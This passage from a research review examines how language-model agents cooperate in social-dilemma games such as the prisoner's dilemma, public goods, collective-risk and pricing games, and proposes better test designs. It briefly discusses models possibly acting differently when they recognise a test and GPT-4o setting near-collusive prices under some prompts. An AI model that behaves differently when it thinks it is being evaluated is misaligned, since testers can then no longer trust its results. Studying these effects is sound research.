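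This experiment shows that language models can misapply written advice from one game to another, but not that training on short prisoner's dilemmas would do the same damage. Anyone can read, edit or delete a lesson in a prompt, and without it the model plays as before. Training changes the model's weights, the internal numbers it uses to produce its output. Those changes affect later play whether or not the prompt mentions the earlier game, and nobody can simply read the weights to see what the model learned. Madmoun and Lahlou did not test fine-tuning, lessons written by people, or a curriculum that starts with games that reward cooperation, and they say such changes might give a different result.

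### Many environments and one partner

If agents trained on one game learn habits that fit only that game, training on many games should help. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, using agents that work together on tasks. They wrote two programs that can generate billions of different solvable coordination problems, and trained agents with a single partner on a wide range of them.

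Agents are usually trained on one fixed task, and they then fail even on very similar tasks. Agents trained across different environments coordinated better with new partners on new problems than agents trained with competing methods, including when the partners were people. Jha and colleagues suggest that variety encourages agents to develop general norms of working together. A routine that depends on one layout fails in others, so training favours behaviour that works in most layouts.

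This complements what Weis and colleagues found in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where agents learned to cooperate after meeting a wide range of partners in a single game. Here one partner was enough because the environments varied. But the two results concern different problems. In a shared task, neither agent gains by letting the other down, so the difficulty is working out who should do what. An agent could become very good at this and still have no defence against a partner who gains by exploiting it.

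### The Red-Black Game

In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied transfer in a game where exploiting the other side does earn more points. The Red-Black Game is a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, each team discusses what to do and then votes for red or black. If both teams choose black, each gains 3 points, and if both choose red, each loses 3. If they choose differently, the team that chose red gains 6 and the other loses 6. Points are multiplied by 3 in round 5, by 5 in round 8 and by 10 in round 10.

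They trained Qwen3-14B to imitate examples that a stronger model, Kimi-K2, wrote while playing the game under five cover stories, including climate policy and vaccine sharing. They kept only examples in which Kimi-K2 cooperated whatever the other team had done and gave reasons based on collective welfare, and they removed any that argued for retaliation, so Qwen3-14B was trained to cooperate unconditionally.

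Always choosing black is the right policy for the two teams' combined score, because in an ordinary round choosing black instead of red raises the total by 6 points whichever colour the other team picks. But it can be a bad policy for a team's own score. Against a team that always chooses red, always choosing black loses 150 points, while always choosing red loses 75. Against tit-for-tat, a team that always chooses black earns 75 points, but one that chooses red only in rounds 8 and 10 earns 111.

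The first transfer test changed only the story. When one trained agent joined four unmodified copies of Qwen3-14B in three stories left out of training, the team's cooperation rate rose from 24.8% to 62.2%. The agent's arguments still worked in these new stories and produced much of the increase. When it could state its vote but not argue for it, the rate was only 38%. But every story had the same payoffs, so the test can't show whether the agent would notice a game in which cooperation is the wrong choice.

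The base model also matters. Teams of unmodified Llama-3.1-8B cooperated in 62% to 70% of rounds on the same three stories, which is about the level the Qwen teams reached with help. Adding one trained Qwen agent raised the Llama teams' cooperation rate to about 92%.

The second test changed nearly everything about the game. It used Sugarscape, a simulated grid where agents need both sugar and spice to survive and get what they lack by trading with neighbours. Either side can break an agreement. Hsing and colleagues ran one population of 100 trained agents and another of 100 unmodified ones, and prompted both to behave as exploiters. In the trained population, 91.5% of interactions ended in a completed trade and 85% of the agents avoided starvation. In the unmodified population, the figures were 21.6% and 13%.

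The learned disposition carried over to a very different game, even with a prompt that encouraged the opposite behaviour. But every trained agent traded only with copies of itself. Agents that honour their agreements will do well when everyone else does too, and the result doesn't show how they would fare against cheats. A tester could put one trained agent among 99 unmodified exploiters and compare its survival with theirs. If it kept trading with neighbours who had repeatedly broken agreements, its cooperation would have carried over to partners with whom cooperating no longer made sense.

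### What changed in each study

These results are hard to compare directly, because the studies changed different things and taught their agents in different ways.

| Study | How the agents learned | What changed in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennant and colleagues | Rewards | Action names and payoffs | The norm carried over; the group-total model cooperated even where that was wrong |
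| An and Du | Rewards | The dilemma, with the same two-option format | Choices moved towards the trained framework |
| *Pedagogical Games* | Rewards | The whole setting | Up to 35% fewer harmful actions, only after public goods training |
| Madmoun and Lahlou | Lessons in the prompt | Payoffs, length of the game and a new option to punish | Payoffs fell by 27.4% |
| Jha and colleagues | Rewards, across many environments | Partners and environments | Better coordination than competing methods |
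| Hsing and colleagues, new stories | Imitation | The story, with the same payoffs | Team cooperation rose from 24.8% to 62.2% |
| Hsing and colleagues, Sugarscape | Imitation | The whole setting, with trained copies as partners | 91.5% of interactions ended in a trade, against 21.6% |

To test whether an agent knows when a learned behaviour is right, the tester has to change the correct answer, and a bigger change to the game doesn't necessarily do that. Sugarscape looks nothing like the Red-Black Game, but a habit of cooperating is still a good policy there when everyone shares it. Cooperation in Sugarscape would therefore show that the behaviour carries over to a very different game, but not that the agent knows when to use it. The coordination game that Tennant and colleagues used looks almost identical to the prisoner's dilemma, but it exposed a failure because its best action is different.

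### Separating a principle from an action

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 is equivalent to a game in which both players start the round with 1 point, and a player who cooperates loses 1 point while the partner gains 3. An agent designed to maximize the players' combined points should therefore cooperate, because the partner gains more than the agent loses.

In the new game, both players begin with 3 points, and cooperating takes 3 points from the player and gives the partner 1. Each player ends with 1 point if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector still ends with 4 and the cooperator with 0. The payoff table is the same as before, except that the 3 and the 1 are swapped. Cooperating still helps the partner, but it lowers the total by 2 points whatever the partner does, so an agent trained on the group total should stop cooperating.

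Suppose the agent was trained only on the original game, where cooperating was called "action1" and listed first. The following tests would distinguish between four things it might have learned.

| Test | Maximise the total | Always help the partner | Output "action1" | Pick the first option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs, names exchanged | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
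| Original payoffs, cooperation listed second | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| Helping costs 3 and gives 1, names and order as in training | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |

Each column has a different pattern, so the three tests together identify which rule the agent follows, if it follows one of these four. The coordination game can't do this, because which action helps the partner depends on what the partner does. The last test also distinguishes the group-total model from one trained on the norm, which should still cooperate after its partner has cooperated.

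A tester could use the same games to check whether broader training would help. The tester would train two groups of at least ten agents each for the same length of time. The first group would train only on the original payoffs. The second would train on many combinations of cost and benefit, about half of which make cooperating wasteful, with the names and the order shuffled each time. The tester would keep some combinations out of training for the test and run the untrained model as a control. If only the second group chose correctly on those combinations, the failure that Tennant and colleagues saw would probably come from training on too narrow a set of games. If both groups failed, the model might be too small to compare the totals, or the training method might not teach it to compare them.

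The tester could also replace the payoff table with a described situation, since even the second group might have learned only a rule for tables of numbers. In one version, a worker can spend one hour to save a colleague three, and in another, three hours to save a colleague one. If the objective is to save the most time overall, the right answer is still known in advance. An agent that helps in both versions has carried over only a habit of helping, while one that helps only in the first has also carried over the practice of weighing the helper's loss against the other's gain.

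## What cooperative actions do and do not show

Many studies summarize an agent's play by its cooperation rate, the share of its moves that were cooperative. Researchers disagree about how much this rate measures. Suppose three agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a partner that always cooperates. One agent always cooperates, one plays tit-for-tat, and one plays grim trigger. All three have a cooperation rate of 100%, however long the game lasts. Against a partner that always defects, however, the first agent would keep cooperating and earn nothing, while the other two would stop cooperating after the first round.

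### The deviation probe

A tester can distinguish these agents by having the partner defect once and then cooperate again. The table shows each agent's next four moves, with C for cooperate and D for defect. It includes win-stay, lose-shift, which also keeps cooperating with a cooperator. The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Agent's strategy | Moves before the partner's defection | Next four moves |
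|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C, C, C, C | C, C, C, C |
| Tit-for-tat | C, C, C, C | D, C, C, C |
| Grim trigger | C, C, C, C | D, D, D, D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C, C, C, C | D, D, D, D |

Win-stay, lose-shift looks like grim trigger here. The partner's defection leaves it with 0 points, so it switches to defecting, earns 5 points and therefore keeps defecting. If the partner defects a second time, both players earn 1 point. Win-stay, lose-shift then returns to cooperation, while grim trigger continues to defect.

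Mutual cooperation shows how an agent responds to only one of the four possible combinations of moves in the previous round. Two cooperative agents could play a thousand rounds without revealing their responses to the other three. To probe those responses, the tester has to create the missing situations, either with a scripted partner or by overriding one agent's move in a game between two learned agents.

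The defection should come in the middle of the game. In the first round it may look like the start of constant defection, and near a known last round the agent may defect anyway. Language models also choose partly at random, so one reply isn't enough. Fifty repetitions estimate the chance of retaliation to within about 14 percentage points.

The probe identifies a policy but doesn't measure how good it is. Over the four rounds in the table, grim trigger earns 20 points, tit-for-tat 14 and always cooperate 12, but this ranking holds only because the scripted partner never retaliates. Whether retaliation is right depends on the objective and on how a real partner would respond.

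Records without a probe can be ambiguous even for a program built to recognise strategies. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to recognise always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift, then applied it to games between language models. When a record fitted several strategies, they gave it all the matching labels. They classed 26.4% of GPT-4o's play as always cooperate and 34.1% as win-stay, lose-shift. An unbroken run of mutual cooperation fits three of the four strategies, so these percentages depend partly on whether GPT-4o's partners ever defected.

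### More contributions, lower payoffs

A high cooperation rate doesn't guarantee that anyone benefited. Madmoun and Lahlou tested this with two multipliers in the four-player public goods game with punishment described in the previous section. Some groups could also exchange non-binding messages.

| Multiplier | Messages | Share contributed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | No | 48% | 184.4 |
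| 1.6 | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4.0 | No | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4.0 | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

With the lower multiplier, messages raised contributions by almost half but lowered payoffs by 31%. Madmoun and Lahlou suggest that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. The loss must have come from punishment, because each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total, and exploitation by free riders only changes how that total is divided.

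The payoff formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how much players spent on punishment. If the percentages are shares of the endowment over ten rounds, contributions alone would have brought the average payoff to 285 tokens with messages and 258 without. The actual payoffs then imply that each player spent about 39 tokens on punishment with messages and 18 without, which a contribution rate does not include.

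Full contribution in the game with the higher multiplier doesn't show that the models would give anything up for the group, because that game is not a social dilemma. With four players and a multiplier of 4, a selfish player loses nothing by contributing everything, and the threat of punishment gives it a reason to. The messages may still have helped the models settle on full contribution, which benefits all of them and requires no sacrifice.

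The payoff of 480 is also puzzling. Four players who contribute everything for ten rounds should earn 800 tokens each, and 480 is what they would earn in six. The contribution rates don't reveal this discrepancy, and Madmoun and Lahlou don't explain it. If only the groups with messages stopped after six rounds, messages raised the average payoff per round from 46 tokens to 80, a much larger gain than the 5% difference in the totals.

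A four-player stag hunt from the same study has a similar problem. Each player earned 10 points if all four hunted the stag. Otherwise, those who hunted it earned nothing and those who hunted a hare earned 3. In groups of four different models, a one-word message raised the cooperation rate from 0% to 48.3%. In groups made up of two pairs of related models, the rate fell from 52.2% to 50.0%, but the average payoff rose from 17.9 to 30.0, with no variation.

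A payoff of exactly 30 for every player fits either three rounds in which everyone hunts the stag or ten in which everyone hunts hares. The list of rules gives three rounds and one prompt gives ten, but neither case produces a cooperation rate of 50%. The rate must measure something other than how often players chose the stag, so a reader can't tell what the models did.

### Cooperation that ignores incentives

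If an agent cooperates because it has weighed the payoffs, changing them enough should change its behaviour. Lu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. They used six sets of payoffs and 50 simulated sessions, and compared the model's choices with those of 112 people in an earlier experiment.

The second player's reply to cooperation is the most informative choice, because it doesn't require guessing the partner's move. The table shows the two sets of payoffs at the extremes. In both, a second player who replies to cooperation by cooperating gets the reward payoff, and one who defects gets the temptation payoff.

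| Reward | Temptation | Gain from defecting | People who cooperated | GPT-4o's cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 90 | 45 | 15% | 90% |
| 75 | 80 | 5 | 50% | 98% |

People cooperated more than three times as often when defection gained them little, while GPT-4o's rate hardly changed. In the first game, even a player who wants the largest total should defect, because defection produces 100 points in all, 10 of them for the first player, compared with 90 for mutual cooperation. GPT-4o's choice was therefore wrong for both the selfish objective and the joint one.

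A strong dislike of earning more than one's partner could make cooperating the right choice, and Lu and colleagues' fitted model of GPT-4o's preferences includes such a dislike. They caution that the model only summarises behaviour, and that GPT-4o may be applying a fixed rule to cooperate when possible. Any such rule must have at least one condition, because GPT-4o cooperated only 2% of the time after its partner had defected.

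More recent models show a similar pattern in a group game. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players started with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 non-refundable units into a shared pool. If the pool fell short of 120 units, everyone lost their remaining savings with probability p.

The best outcome for the group depends on the risk p. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 units with probability 1 − p, for an expected 40(1 − p). If everyone contributes a fair share of 20, each player keeps 20 for certain. The group should therefore contribute nothing when p is below one half and reach the target when p is above it. Contributing nothing is also an equilibrium for any p below 1, because one player can't reach the target alone. At p = 0, contributing is a mistake whether a player cares about itself or the group,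 because there is no loss to prevent.

Each model played with five copies of itself, at eleven risk levels from 0 to 1. The last two columns cover all eleven levels.

| Model | Units contributed per player at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Average expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
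| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

Perfect play would earn an average of 25.5 units. Gemini and Grok both reached the target in every game, but Grok's groups kept contributing afterwards and ended with a quarter as much. Qwen typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. That is 90% cooperation if measured by the share of rounds in which a player contributed, but Qwen's groups nearly always missed the target.

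GPT-5.6 Luna was the only model to contribute nothing at zero risk. It contributed about 20 units at every other risk level, so it responded to whether there was a risk but not to its size. A very risk-averse player might do the same, because the catastrophe takes everything, but risk aversion can't explain why the other four models contributed at zero risk.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues also had each model play with five scripted partners. When the partners never contribute, the target soon becomes impossible to reach. After six such rounds, even if every player gave the maximum in the last four, they would add only 96 units, which is enough only if the model gave the maximum in all six earlier rounds. Qwen contributed an average of 12.1 units after success had become impossible, and Grok contributed 11.1. Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed almost nothing after that point.

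This comparison is fair even though the models didn't know their partners were scripted, because no belief about a partner can justify contributing once the outcome is settled. Some of the contributions made after that point might be due to arithmetic mistakes, since the prompt listed past contributions without adding them up.

Ignorance of the odds doesn't seem to be the main cause. In separate questions, Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna usually picked the strategy with the higher expected payoff and changed their answer as the risk changed, but their contributions stayed almost the same. Testing the models only by asking what they should do would therefore have overestimated how well they play.

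### Cooperation that depends on the company

The study by Hu and colleagues appears to show models responding too well to their surroundings. They ran 108 games with GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and added one or two programs that always contributed to some of the groups. Without the programs, contributions started at around 55% of the players' wealth and fell by about 3 percentage points a round. Adding one program almost stopped the fall, and adding two led to a slight rise.

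Hu and colleagues asked each agent to predict what the others would contribute, then compared that prediction with the agent's own contribution. An agent that expects the others to give 60% but gives 55% is free riding slightly by its own estimate. The more unconditional contributors a group contained, the less its other members gave relative to their predictions. When the agents later played one round with nine strangers, having had such contributors in their earlier group made no significant difference. Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had complied with their surroundings without adopting a norm.

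Players may also have given out of self-interest. They carried their wealth from round to round, which can make giving profitable even for a selfish player. For example, if the nine others always contribute half their wealth, giving a token costs 0.7 tokens now but returns about 1.15 over the next two rounds, so a player earns more by giving than by keeping in the first eight of the ten rounds.

The final test had only one round, so a selfish player should have given nothing. An agent that understood the rules and cared only about its own wealth would therefore contribute in the long game and stop in the one-round test. Stopping doesn't distinguish such an agent from one that merely complied. A cleaner test would give players a fresh endowment in every round, so that giving lowers a player's own wealth both before and after the other players change.

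### Free riding can be a habit too

Lu and colleagues gave the same games to GPT-4o and to two models built to reason step by step, o3-mini and o4-mini. Unlike GPT-4o, the reasoning models almost never cooperated, except that they accepted offers in a bargaining game where refusing would have lost them points. Lu and colleagues describe this behavior as rational and sensitive to incentives. But defection is the best selfish choice in every version of the prisoner's dilemma they used, so an agent that always defected would have made the same moves in those games.

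DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, had a habit of this kind when Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested it in 250 repeated games, 50 against each of five fixed partners. Against a partner that picked at random, the model identified the partner correctly only 26% of the time by the end of its reasoning, but gave the best action, defection, an average probability of 87%. It tended to defect when uncertain, which happened to be right in this case. The same tendency lowered its payoff against grim trigger. Against tit-for-tat, the model increasingly mistook its partner for a constant defector as mutual defections accumulated, and kept defecting.

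*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) tested whether a moral reason to cooperate changes whether models cooperate. Its test, MoralSim, puts the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game into stories about honouring a contract, protecting users' privacy or making a product that doesn't harm the environment. In one story, two companies can each violate their users' privacy to win customers from the other. Nine models, whose prompts gave no explicit goal, played against scripted partners that always cooperated or always defected.

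The table shows six of the nine. The last column gives how often a model's move matched its partner's previous one. (In the public goods game, it measures how close the two contributions were.)

| Model | Cooperation without a moral story | Cooperation with one | Match with the partner's last move, with a moral story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 57.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 76.1% |
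| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% | 55.8% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% | 55.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 55.6% |

All nine models cooperated more when the story gave them a moral reason, but none did so consistently. Two of the three reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, cooperated least. The third, o3-mini, cooperated about as much as Llama, which doesn't reason step by step. DeepSeek-V3, which also lacks step-by-step reasoning, reached only 22.7% cooperation, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the differences.

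Claude and Llama cooperated at fairly similar rates, but Claude followed its partner's behaviour much more closely. If half the partners always cooperate and half always defect, an agent that always makes the same move would match its partner's move 50% of the time, while tit-for-tat would match it 100% of the time. So Claude cooperated less than GPT-4o partly because it retaliated against defectors. MoralSim's score counts every defection as a failure, but whether retaliation is a moral failure depends on whether a partner's broken promise releases the agent from its own.

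Backmann and colleagues also report payoffs, but these add little to the cooperation rates. They compare each round's payoff with the best and worst the agent could have earned against the partner's move in that round. Defecting is always best within a round, so the payoff score is roughly 100% minus the cooperation rate. This measure is reasonable with partners that never react. Against tit-for-tat, a defection would raise the score even if it lost the agent more points in the next round than it gained.

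GPT-4o's results also conflict across studies. It cooperated about 97% of the time as first player in Lu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas, but only 20% of the time in MoralSim when the game had no moral story. Half of its MoralSim games were against defectors, but that can't fully explain the difference, because a model that cooperated with every cooperator and no defector would still cooperate about 50% of the time. The studies also used different prompts and game lengths. A cooperation rate therefore describes a model in a particular test, and two models can be safely compared only when both took the same test.

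### Wording, stakes and familiar games

Small changes in wording don't always matter. When Backmann and colleagues gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 three paraphrases of each of two prompts, cooperation changed by an average of only 1.8 percentage points. But the paraphrases kept the story the same, and adding a moral story had raised GPT-4o's cooperation by 48 points.

In the collective-risk game, the effect of the prompt's wording depended on the model. Huynh, Pham and colleagues removed two phrases that hinted at an equal split. Three models contributed about as much as before, but Qwen's average rose from 18.4 units to 34.7. One rewording that kept all the rules lowered Grok's average from 35.1 to 20.6. A tester who used only one prompt could have mistaken either model's failure for a stable trait.

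Stating the player's objective had a larger effect on the zero-risk test. The original prompt had not given one. When a new prompt said that only the player's own final cash mattered, Claude Haiku's average contribution at zero risk fell to 0.3 units, Gemini's to 1.4 and Qwen's to 4.8, but Grok's was still 36.7. At 10% risk, however, Claude Haiku and Gemini still contributed about 20 units. Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution at 10% risk to the fair share at 90%.

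The scale of the payoffs can also affect a model's choices, although multiplying them all by the same number does not change the best play. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues tested this in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, using the original payoffs, one tenth of those payoffs and ten times those payoffs. GPT-4o became more selfish as the numbers shrank, Mistral Large did the opposite and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear pattern. But when Lu and colleagues changed the value of a point from 50 cents to 5,000 dollars, GPT-4o's choices stayed the same. One possible reason for the different results is that models handle a larger value per point differently from payoffs written as decimals, though the tests also differed in other ways.

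Several models also reversed their behaviour when Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues switched the prompt from English to Vietnamese. The researchers suspect that in one Vietnamese condition Claude 3.5 Haiku tried to maximise penalties it should have minimised.

The paper describes the numbers in the table as payoffs in its methods section but as penalties in its results. "Option A" is labelled defection, which is correct if the numbers are penalties, but it is cooperation if they are payoffs. Every cooperation rate in the experiment therefore depends on which description the models received.

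In a familiar game, a model may also be recalling advice from its training data. When Huynh, Pham and colleagues removed the game's name and the moral language from their prompt, most of the models still contributed at zero risk. The name was evidently not the main cause of these contributions, but a model could still recognise the game from its rules. A better check is to change the rules so that the usual advice is wrong, as in the coordination game where "defect" is best for everyone.

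There is less evidence on whether models play differently when they recognise a test. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 gave more than it expected of others when its contributions were public and the group contained two unconditional contributors. But it was responding to other players who could see its moves, which it could do without suspecting a test. The prompt that told models to care only about cash also told them they were in a paid experiment, so either statement could have changed their play. A tester could separate the two effects by giving each statement in a separate prompt. A stricter comparison would put the same payoffs into an ordinary work task and check whether the model makes the same choices.

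### High prices and failed learning

Similarly, two pricing algorithms may keep prices high because each would punish the other for undercutting, or because neither has learned that undercutting is profitable. An observer who sees only the prices can't tell which. The learning program that wrongly cooperated with grim trigger at a discount factor of 0.2 had also failed to learn that defecting would earn it more.

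The tester can use the deviation probe here too, by lowering one seller's price for a single period, restoring it, and watching the other seller. If the other seller responds with a temporary price cut, that suggests punishment. No response suggests that it isn't defending the high price. In that case, the tester can train a new seller against it to find out whether undercutting would have been profitable.

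The price level alone is hard to interpret, as Lu and colleagues' pricing experiment shows. GPT-4o set prices close to those of a monopoly when its prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, but only modestly above the competitive level when the prompt stressed competition. The high prices therefore depended heavily on the instructions, and we can't tell from the prices alone whether GPT-4o would have punished a rival that charged less.

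### When counting is enough

Counting cooperative actions is still useful because it requires no solved game and no special partners, so a researcher can apply it to almost any record of play. It also makes versions of a model easy to compare. If a model's cooperation rate on the same test falls from 90% to 40% after an update, something has changed, even if the researcher can't tell what from the count.

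A count can also be enough when only the outcome matters. A regulator who wants to know how often a company's agent violates users' privacy can count the violations without knowing the agent's reasons. But counting actions works only if they determine the outcome in a simple way. In the collective-risk game, Qwen contributed in nine of ten rounds, but this helped its group very little without the last contribution.

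For predicting what an agent will do with other partners or payoffs, the count needs support from other measurements. Much of this can come from the same records. A researcher can calculate the cooperation rate separately after each combination of moves in the previous round, which distinguishes retaliation from constant defection. If some combinations never occurred, the deviation probe can supply them. Three results are worth reporting beside the overall rate:

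- **Payoffs.** Each player's total over the whole game, with any spending on punishment, and the best total attainable under the stated objective.
- **Response to deviation.** The agent's moves after its partner defects once and returns to cooperation, and after a second defection.
- **Response to changed incentives.** The cooperation rate after a change that makes cooperation wrong, such as zero risk in the collective-risk game or a public goods multiplier below 1.

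Huynh, Pham and colleagues recommend also reporting contributions made after the outcome is settled, which requires no extra games. The deviation probe need not make a study larger either. A researcher who had planned 100 games with a cooperative partner could leave 50 unchanged and have the partner defect halfway through the other 50. Testing changed incentives requires a second set of games, but the researcher can reuse the prompt and change only the numbers.
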